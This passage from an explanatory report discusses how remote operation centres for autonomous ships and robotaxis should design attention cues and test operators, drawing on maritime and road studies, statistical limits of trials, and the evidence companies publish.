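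Some designers go further and surround the operator with the scene. In *Exploring the Impact of Immersion on Situational Awareness and Trust*, Gregor had 39 people monitor a simulated autonomous container ship in the Arctic through three virtual-reality displays with different levels of immersion. Participants preferred the least immersive display, but they showed signs of better situation awareness with the middle one and had more motion sickness with the most immersive. Immersion suits an operator concentrating on one ship better than an operator keeping track of six.

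### Sound and vibration

Operators can miss a visual cue if they are looking elsewhere. Jei and colleagues therefore placed their cues near the busiest part of the main map, and they are now testing added sound. Spatial sound, which seems to come from a particular direction, could prompt an operator to turn towards the correct screen, but in a ship centre it has to compete with radio calls and other alerts.

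The evidence on sound is mixed. Lim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with several drones in which vibration markedly improved performance and sound had very little effect. Other research found that sounds improve drivers' awareness in simulated accidents. Neither result shows how well an operator would notice a directional sound in a room where colleagues are receiving their own. Headphones would keep the sounds separate, but they could stop the operator from hearing a colleague call for help.

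An operator can feel a vibration cue without anyone else hearing it. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a vest with 40 small motors on 18 participants. In each trial, up to three other vehicles converged on a simulated automated car or drone. The participants saw four camera views, felt vibrations that showed where the hazards were coming from, or had both. They then reported the number, position and order of the hazards and rated their own awareness and workload.

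| Average rating | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

People with the vest rated their awareness significantly higher than people with screens alone, and their workload was not significantly different. Adding the screens to the vest did not significantly increase overall awareness, but it improved ratings of understanding.

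These ratings measure how aware participants felt. The researchers did not analyse how many hazards participants located correctly, and they cite evidence that this kind of rating is closely associated with confidence. Participants wearing the vest with the screens switched off could not have known what the hazards looked like, yet they felt more aware than participants who could see them. The vest's signals were also always correct, whereas participants using only the screens had to find each hazard themselves. A fairer test would include hazards that the vest missed.

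The experiment is more useful as a guide to designing vibrations. In pilot tests, vibrations that swept across the body confused people when there were several hazards, so the researchers used a single one-second pulse for each hazard. Participants needed 8 to 10 minutes to learn the positions. Jei and colleagues also warn that people can misread where a vibration is or what it means.

A vibrating vest suits an operator driving one vehicle, because a pulse on the left can mean a hazard on the left. For an operator supervising six ships, the same pulse could mean the left side of one ship or the ship on the left-hand screen. A centre should choose one meaning and use it everywhere. For most monitoring, a single pulse that means "look at the alert list" would be easier to learn.

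### A digital assistant for vessel traffic operators

Vessel traffic operators work ashore and advise ships by radio in busy or difficult waters. They do not control the ships, but they monitor many vessels on screens, much as a remote operator would. *Evaluation of a Digital Assistant Concept for Vessel Traffic Service Operators* (Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant with four operators from two Swedish centres, each with 6 to 18 years of experience.

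The assistant showed short messages about events such as a lost AIS signal, a ship leaving its route or a ship heading for shallow water. Some messages only gave information, while others suggested an action or offered to contact the ship. A researcher triggered each message by hand, which let the team test the idea before building the software.

The operators found the messages concise, relevant and potentially helpful in stressful situations. But the messages appeared on a separate screen, so the operators had to stop watching the traffic to read them. They suggested placing each message beside the ship or area it concerned, or showing it only when they moved the mouse there, and keeping a list of past messages. One operator said of the assistant that "it delegated tasks to me", and the operators also wanted to be able to give it tasks.

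All four preferred the radio for urgent contact with a ship. The operator can tell from a voice whether the crew have understood, but not from a click on "acknowledge". If the assistant sent a message, they wanted the screen to show whether the ship had received and acknowledged it. The centre for an uncrewed ship will still need this when its operator contacts a crewed vessel nearby.

A related Swedish project tested automatic detection of unusual ship movements along stretches of coast that no traffic centre monitors. Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues (2025), in *Assisting anomaly detection in maritime shore-based operator work*, showed the concept to four shore-based operators. In the simulation, a ship ran aground within about two minutes of the start, but the operators wanted suggestions 10 to 15 minutes ahead. At 12 knots, a ship travels two to three nautical miles in 10 to 15 minutes,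 compared with less than half a nautical mile in two.

Earlier warnings are harder to get right, because a ship that is slightly off its route 15 minutes before a reef will often correct its course. The operators therefore asked to see what each warning was based on and to replay the ship's earlier movements. They also asked who would watch their own area while they dealt with a warning from somewhere else, which a centre has to decide before it switches on such a system.

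### A cue can hide other hazards

A cue that directs attention to one hazard takes it away from everything else. *EyeFrame* shows that even an irrelevant cue slows people's reactions. The researchers told the second group that their frames were random, but these participants still reacted more slowly than people who saw no frames.

The following numbers are illustrative. Without cues, operators notice 80% of the hazards that the software can detect and 60% of those it cannot. With cues, they notice 95% of the detectable hazards but only 40% of the others, because they search less. If the software can detect half of all hazards, operators notice 67.5% of hazards with cues and 70% without. Cues help only when the software can detect more than about 57% of hazards. A supplier's demonstration in which the software detects every hazard will therefore always show a benefit from cues.

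One remedy is to remind operators about areas they have not viewed, as *EyeFrame* did, because the software does not need to detect a hazard there to do this. In the experiment, such reminders spread attention more evenly, but the task was a game with no rare, dangerous events.

### A cue can be confidently wrong

Guidance software, like the software that ranks a fleet, cannot highlight a danger that the sensors have missed. It may instead send the operator to a ship with a minor fault because that is the worst problem it has detected. The bright border also makes the software's choice look authoritative, much as "highly confident" labels made students more likely to accept wrong advice.

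A cue should therefore come with its reason and the sensor evidence, as an alert should. The Swedish operators asked for this kind of information, but neither Swedish study tested whether it helps people reject a wrong cue.

### A cue can come at a bad moment

In the Swedish test of the digital assistant, one operator was dealing with a ship that was dragging its anchor when a message appeared saying that the operator had not looked at a different area for 20 minutes. The reminder was accurate, but the operator's reaction was "I don't care about that".

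Software can avoid this by setting the latest time at which each cue would still be useful. A reminder about a quiet area can usually wait five minutes, until the operator has finished a radio call, but a collision warning cannot. When that time passes, the task can go to a colleague, as with unacknowledged warnings. Operators in both Swedish studies raised the problem of competing tasks. Those who tried the assistant wanted it to take their workload into account, but neither study tested a version that did.

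Gaze-based cues may not help operators recover from an interruption either. Jei and colleagues took participants away from the mission twice and measured how long they took to make a decision after returning. For complex decisions, the median was 11 seconds without guidance and 7 with it, but times varied so much that the difference was not significant. For simple decisions, the medians were 4 and 5 seconds, respectively.

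### Looking without seeing

An eye tracker records where a person looked but not whether they understood what they saw. On 14 July 2009, a Swedish traffic operator noticed an unusual movement on the radar and marked it for tracking. The echo had no AIS signal, so the operator assumed it was a fishing vessel. About half an hour later, the crew of the chemical tanker Maria M called to say that they had run aground. A gaze-based system would have recorded that the operator had looked at the echo and might have withdrawn its cue while the operator still needed it.

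Praetorius and colleagues use this accident to show that operators can have the information and still lack help in interpreting it. For serious hazards, the software should require more than a glance before it removes a cue. It could ask the operator to identify the vessel or choose an action, and restore the cue if the vessel continues towards danger. This takes more time, so it suits a few serious cases. The gaze experiments did not test this approach.

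### Discomfort and privacy

Very noticeable cues can annoy people and sometimes worsen their performance, according to earlier research that Jei and colleagues cite. Their own participants did not complain, but most had not noticed the cues. Cues subtle enough to avoid annoying people may also fail to attract attention when it matters.

The equipment seems easy to tolerate for a short time. In the Oslo fjord study, all but one participant forgot they were wearing eye-tracking glasses, and that one had noticed that the lenses differed from their usual ones. But these were volunteers in a 12-minute test. An operator who wears such glasses every day may worry that a manager will use the recordings to measure idle time or assign blame after an accident. An operator who feels watched may also start looking at screens just so that the tracker records it.

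A centre can reduce these concerns by deleting gaze data at the end of each shift, barring its use in performance reviews and letting operators switch the tracker off. Accident investigators may need some of the deleted data, so the centre should agree with staff beforehand which incidents justify keeping a recording. The published experiments did not test whether such rules make operators more willing to accept eye tracking. The mouse-based version of *EyeFrame* avoids recording gaze, but it cannot detect when an operator has looked at a ship without clicking on it.

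## Testing the arrangement before and during service

The experiments on displays and cues mostly tested one feature at a time, but an operations centre has to work as a whole. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that a robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe in combination. Even an excellent operator cannot help if the car does not send a request for assistance. Testing should therefore cover vehicles, software, data links and staff together. It can begin on paper before the centre is built, and it has to continue once the centre is in service.

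### Predicting errors before the centre exists

Designers can find many likely mistakes from a detailed description of the operator's tasks. Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, did this for an uncrewed survey vessel whose control system was still under development. The method has five steps:

1. Break the operator's goal into smaller tasks until each is a single action or check.
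2. Classify each one as an action, a check, a selection, or the retrieval or communication of information.
3. Go through a standard list of ways in which that kind of step can go wrong, such as omitting it or doing it to the wrong object.
4. For each credible error, note the consequences and whether a later step could correct it, then rate its likelihood and severity.
5. Propose a design change for the more serious errors.

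Lynch built the task list from training materials, design documents and observation of software tests. Three specialists who had operated the prototype then corrected the list. The final version had 421 operations, but only 55 belonged to a survey that went to plan, and most of those were checks. The other 366 dealt with alerts, faults and hazards. A demonstration of a trouble-free voyage would therefore cover only about an eighth of the listed operations.

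The analysis predicted 510 errors. In 166, the operator failed to act, for example by not taking manual control. In 89, the operator did the right thing to the wrong object, such as changing the speed instead of the heading, and in 76 the operator skipped a check. Lynch rated 94% of the errors as unlikely, but 77 as highly critical. She grouped the more important ones into 46 key errors, with a remedy for each. For example, if the depth sensor failed, the display would prompt the operator to check the depth from another source.

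About half of the 46 remedies add a prompt, and several others make alerts more noticeable. Each remedy is reasonable alone, but a centre that adopted them all could create the overload that crews already report on ships' bridges. The method is also applied to one step at a time, so it is poorly suited to finding a fault that makes several displays wrong together. Its likelihood ratings come from specialists' documents, not from watching operators. The predicted errors are most useful as a source of test scenarios.

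### Four scenarios

A test plan should include at least the following four situations. The examples are illustrative.

| Scenario | Road version | Ship version | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent common-cause fault | A fault in the link delays every camera view by eight seconds, with no warning | The satellite position drifts north at one knot, and the chart, AIS and fleet map all follow it | The operator stops trusting all the affected displays and finds an independent source |
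| Wrong but plausible source | A person in a reflective jacket waves the car into a closed road | The compass drifts by a few degrees, which rotates the radar picture | The operator identifies the faulty source and does not act on it |
| Two cases at once | One car blocks an ambulance while another reports a collision | A fishing boat crosses ahead of one ship while another raises a louder engine alarm | The operator takes the case where help matters more and hands over the other |
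| Hours in which nothing happens | A night shift with a few routine requests | Four hours in open sea, with a small boat near the end for some participants | The operator notices the late event and raises no false ones |

Each scenario needs a harmless counterpart, such as a real current instead of a drifting satellite position, or a real police officer instead of a stranger in a reflective jacket. If every oddity in the test is a fault, an operator who stops for everything will get a perfect score.

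Testers should base the time limit for detecting a fault on how soon it would become dangerous, and set that limit before they see any results. In the satellite example, the autopilot's correction pushes the ship south at one knot, or about 31 metres a minute. If a shoal lies 900 metres south of the planned line, the ship reaches it after 29 minutes. If the operator's decision and the ship's turn together take five minutes, the operator must detect the fault within 24 minutes.

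Earlier research suggests that many people would struggle with such faults. Lynch cites an experiment by Chan and others in which 70% of navigation officers failed to detect a drifting gyrocompass while monitoring radar displays. In another, by Palbar Misas and others, navigation students took eight minutes on average to stop trusting a faulty system, although most had trusted it only slightly. At 12 knots, a ship travels 1.6 nautical miles in that time.

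The quiet scenario takes the most simulator time. Twenty operators who each sit through four hours use 80 hours and produce at most 20 observations of a late event. Short, busy sessions, which researchers understandably prefer, cannot show how attention declines over a watch.

### Measures and their limits

No single measure is enough, because an operator can detect a fault and still respond badly, or make the right decision by luck.

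| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the operator noticed the fault | Whether the operator understood it |
| Time to a correct decision | Whether help would come before the deadline | How people fared who never reached one |
| Choice of source | Whether the operator used an independent check | Whether the operator knew that it was independent |
| Unnecessary stops | What the operator's caution costs | Whether that caution would survive pressure to keep traffic moving |
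| Situation-awareness questions | What the operator knew at that moment | What the operator would have looked up when needed |
| Workload ratings | How demanding the task felt | Whether the operator's decisions were right |
| Gaze | Where the operator looked, and in what order | Whether the operator understood what was there |

The share of operators who decide correctly before the deadline is more important than the average decision time, which can mislead by leaving out those who fail. If six of ten operators decide correctly after a minute and the other four never do, the average for those who succeeded looks excellent at one minute, even though four operators missed the deadline.

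To test situation awareness, testers pause the simulation, blank the screens and ask participants questions, such as which ship is closest to shallow water or which source its position comes from. They then compare the answers with the simulator's records. The questions can teach participants what to watch, so testers should vary them and include some runs without any.

Self-ratings are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues, who tested the vibrating vest, found that rated workload rose consistently with the demands of the situation. But the awareness questionnaire includes questions about how demanding the situation is, so some of that agreement comes from the questions themselves.

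Gaze data can also be lost when they matter most. Høstmark and colleagues had usable recordings from six of the eight mariners in the Oslo fjord study, but had to drop two more when they analysed how attention shifted as a ship came onto a collision course, leaving four.

### How many trials are enough

Serious faults are rare, so a centre can pass a large test and still have an unacceptable miss rate. Suppose operators miss a fault with probability *p* and each trial is independent. The chance of no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

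(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For more than about 30 trials, the answer is close to 3 ÷ *n*.

| Trials without a miss | The true miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One miss in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. A centre that wanted to show a rate below 1% while allowing for one miss would need roughly 475 trials.

Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how often operators face a dangerous case. In the earlier staffing example, a robotaxi fleet made an assumed 400,000 requests a week. If one request in 1,000 could lead to an injury, a 1% miss rate would mean about four dangerous mistakes a week, and a perfect score in 300 trials could not rule out that miss rate.

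Trials are also rarely independent. If ten operators each do 30, a habit that makes one operator miss a fault may affect all 30 of that person's trials. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *r* measures how alike one person's results are. With an *r* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so the 300 trials count as about 77 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to about 4%.

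Comparing two designs also requires many people. A centre would need about 200 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 90% in the share of faults noticed. If only eight mariners take part and six notice the fault, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%.

### Why tests flatter operators

People who expect faults find more of them, partly because they need less evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory shows how large this effect can be. In a test where half the runs contain faults, an operator with a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2 might reasonably set a neutral threshold and detect 84% of faults, with false reports in 16% of harmless runs. After months of quiet service, the same operator might want much stronger evidence. If the threshold rises by one standard deviation and sensitivity stays the same, false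 reports fall to 2%, but detection falls to 50%.

Testers can reduce this effect by keeping faults rare, hiding the purpose of the session and analysing each person's first unexpected fault separately, because participants know what sort of test they are in after that. Each operator can be properly surprised only once or twice, so a centre with 20 operators gets about 20 such observations. Even if the operators caught every fault, their true miss rate could still be 14%.

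Students are available in large numbers as test participants, so they are useful for comparing two layouts, but they lack professional habits, both good and bad. Experienced operators are scarce. Of the 11 people Lynch interviewed about trust in uncrewed vessels, five had never operated one. A sensible compromise is to use larger groups of novices to discard weak designs and reserve the centre's own operators for the acceptance test.

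Mistakes in a simulator have no real consequences, and some simulator studies do not let participants take control. The mariners in the Oslo fjord study could only say aloud what they would have done. A participant who says "I would take manual control" has not had to find the right button, wait for the link or see how the ship responds. All eight mariners also knew the area from sailing there, so the results may not apply to operators who supervise ships on unfamiliar coasts.

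### From the simulator to the sea

IMO recommends simulation before a ship's full-scale test but says in the MASS Code that simulation should not replace it. Remote operators should take an active part in validating the systems "in real-case scenarios" before the ship or centre receives its certificates. This gives them a chance to object to a confusing display while the designer can still change it. The Code doesn't specify how many operators should take part or how well they must perform, so the centre has to agree both with the authority that approves the ship.

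The Code's test plan covers incorrect and unexpected inputs, including their order and timing, as well as the system's response to faults and its fallback states. Its risk assessment should also consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. These provisions give an assessor good grounds to ask for the drifting-satellite scenario.

The tests must not create new hazards. If a centre feeds a false position into a ship's network at sea, a crew on board should follow the true position on a separate receiver and be able to take over at once. The IMO lets a ship begin operating under a provisional certificate while testing continues, but only for a limited period, in a limited area and with extra protection.

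Approval applies to the arrangement that the centre tested. IMO says the authority may need to review its assumptions if a second ship joins a centre approved for one. Major software changes may also require a new survey. A road centre should follow the same rule when it adds a city, raises the number of cars per operator or changes what triggers a car's request for help.

### Competence schemes

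Several schemes list what a remote operator should be able to do. Under the UK's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework*, managers in a ship operations centre should be able to identify promptly when a sensor system gives unreliable output, and to recognise when automated sensors provide little information. They must also notice when automation has exceeded safe limits and intervene.

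*Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023), written for the European Maritime Safety Agency, sets out minimum competences for navigators, engineers and system administrators who work with ships of at least 30 metres. Navigators must be able to assess the reliability of sensor values and the "interdependencies between different elements of information", which is close to judging whether two sources share a cause. Senior navigators must also interpret errors that follow from earlier ones.

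These are the right skills, but the lists do not measure them. The UK tables set no time limit for "promptly". To show that they can identify unreliable sensors, candidates may offer evidence from one or more of an approved training programme, simulator training, practical training or an examination. A candidate might therefore qualify by describing a fault without having found one. An operations centre can test the same requirement by requiring the operator to name the compass as the faulty source before its error has taken the ship 200 metres off course.

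Road requirements are less uniform. Sauvain, writing for the Swiss Association for Autonomous Mobility, describes a federal report on authorising remote driving in Switzerland. The report covers how much network delay a driver can manage, how to filter false alarms and what skills operators need. Waymo (2026) says it checks its agents' driving and criminal records and tests their colour vision and spatial recognition. These checks can exclude unsuitable applicants, but they do not measure how often the people Waymo hires give wrong answers.

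### Planted cases and reviews in service

Service provides far more observations than a simulator can. One way to test the arrangement during service is to plant recorded requests with known answers among the real ones. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of bags.

Suppose a centre has 70 agents on duty in each of three daily shifts and gives each agent one planted case per shift. The 210 cases a day would take about 2.6 hours of staff time at 45 seconds each. The centre would collect 3,000 cases in just over two weeks, although the cases would still not be fully independent.

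Planted cases need several precautions:

- The operator's answer must not reach a vehicle.
- Operators should know that the centre plants cases, but not which ones they are.
- The recordings must look current, because the wrong weather or an old software label would give them away.
- A real emergency must immediately replace a planted case on the screen.

It is better to plant cases during a few busy shifts, with extra staff to avoid delaying real vehicles, than only at quiet times. Quiet-time tests don't measure performance in busy periods, when mistakes are probably more common. Planted faults also make operators expect faults, which may keep them more alert, so a centre that stops planting them can no longer assume the same detection rate.

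A fake hazard used to test a remote ship operator could make the operator turn a real vessel. The centre should run these tests on a separate training workstation, or on one whose commands cannot reach any ship, while a colleague watches the real ships.

The second method is to compare operators' past answers with recordings. Reviewers should take a random sample and judge each scene before they see the operator's answer. They can also use later video or another vehicle's camera to establish what was there. Reviewing only accidents would miss most mistakes, since a wrong answer often does no harm, as in the Austin school bus case.

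If reviewers find five wrong answers in a random sample of 1,000, the estimated error rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could be between about 0.2% and 1.2%. At 400,000 requests a week, that is about 600 to 4,700 wrong answers. Most may be trivial, so the centre should count wrong permission to go separately from wrong advice to stay, and take a larger sample of cases near school buses, railway crossings and emergency scenes.

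Such reviews depend on good records. IMO says ship data should remain available for at least 30 days and be detailed enough to reconstruct the whole operation, including remote operations and automated decisions. A centre that reviews its answers every three months would need to keep the data longer. The recording should include what the operator's screen showed, because clear video stored on the vehicle cannot show that the operator received a frozen picture.

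### Monitoring the operator's state

Cars already use cameras to detect tired or distracted drivers. In 2025, the Swedish pre-study REMOSAFE examined whether the same technology could help remote operators. Four workshops led to the conclusion that it could, according to the *Final Report* summary from SAFER, a Swedish research centre for vehicle and traffic safety. The systems could detect fatigue and distraction as they happen and provide data for improving the work environment.

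The pre-study also found that current systems cannot distinguish harmful behaviour from deliberate ways of staying focused. An operator who stands up, stretches or looks away from the screens may be losing concentration or restoring it, and software designed for drivers could flag the behaviour in either case.

The workshops gathered expert judgements but did not measure how many tired operators such a system would detect. A follow-on Swedish project, DREAM, is meant to develop and evaluate a whole remote operation centre. SAFER lists the project's budget as 26.6 million kronor and its end date as January 2029. Until there are results from working centres, a fatigue warning is better treated as a reason to offer an operator a break than as proof that the operator was inattentive.

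Privacy is harder to settle. The summary of REMOSAFE suggests using the data to manage liability for incidents, but reports no findings on privacy. Eye tracking already raises worries about blame, and this use would add to them. Besides the limits suggested for gaze data, a centre can analyse the images at the workstation and store only the warning. IMO's rules on data records do not specify whether a complete record of remote operations must include the operator's eyes and posture, so ship centres should resolve this with the authority before installing the cameras.

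### Evidence for an outside assessor

An assessor should see the test plan with its pass marks, the results of every run (including abandoned ones), and a list of changes since the tests. The assessor should also watch a night shift and a busy one. The table below lists the most useful evidence from service, along with what the seven American companies that answered Senator Markey have made public.

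| Evidence | What it helps to judge | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per mile, by type and hour | Workload, and how much the cars depend on people | None of the seven |
| Wrong answers, with "go" and "stay" separate | How often operators add danger or delay | None of the seven |
| Advice that vehicles rejected, and how much of it was wrong | Whether the software's protection works | None of the seven |
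| Typical delay | Whether operators see current pictures | Waymo, May Mobility, Nuro and Motional |
| Worst-case delay | Whether the fallback state starts in time | May Mobility and Zoox |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers Tesla's silence about the frequency of interventions especially worrying because its operators can drive the cars.

Waymo has gone furthest in opening its operations to outside review. Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, spent several months auditing its remote assistance and its safety case, the formal argument that its cars are safe. The audit of remote assistance covered training and working practices and included a site visit of several days. The auditors confirmed that the programme followed an industry consortium's best practice. This is useful evidence that Waymo has suitable procedures and uses them. But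 the announcement includes no request rate or wrong-answer rate, so readers cannot tell how well the procedures work. The wrong answer in Austin about two months later shows why an assessor needs results as well as procedures, though it does not discredit the audit.

Companies have a fair reason to worry about publishing a single request rate. A car that requests confirmation at every dark traffic light may be safer than one that proceeds without it, but its higher rate would make it look more dependent on people. A company could also lower its rate quickly by programming its cars to send fewer requests. Publishing requests by type, alongside wrong answers and incidents, would make the rate much harder to misread or manipulate. A company that considers these details commercially sensitive can show them to a regulator in confidence and publish only the totals.
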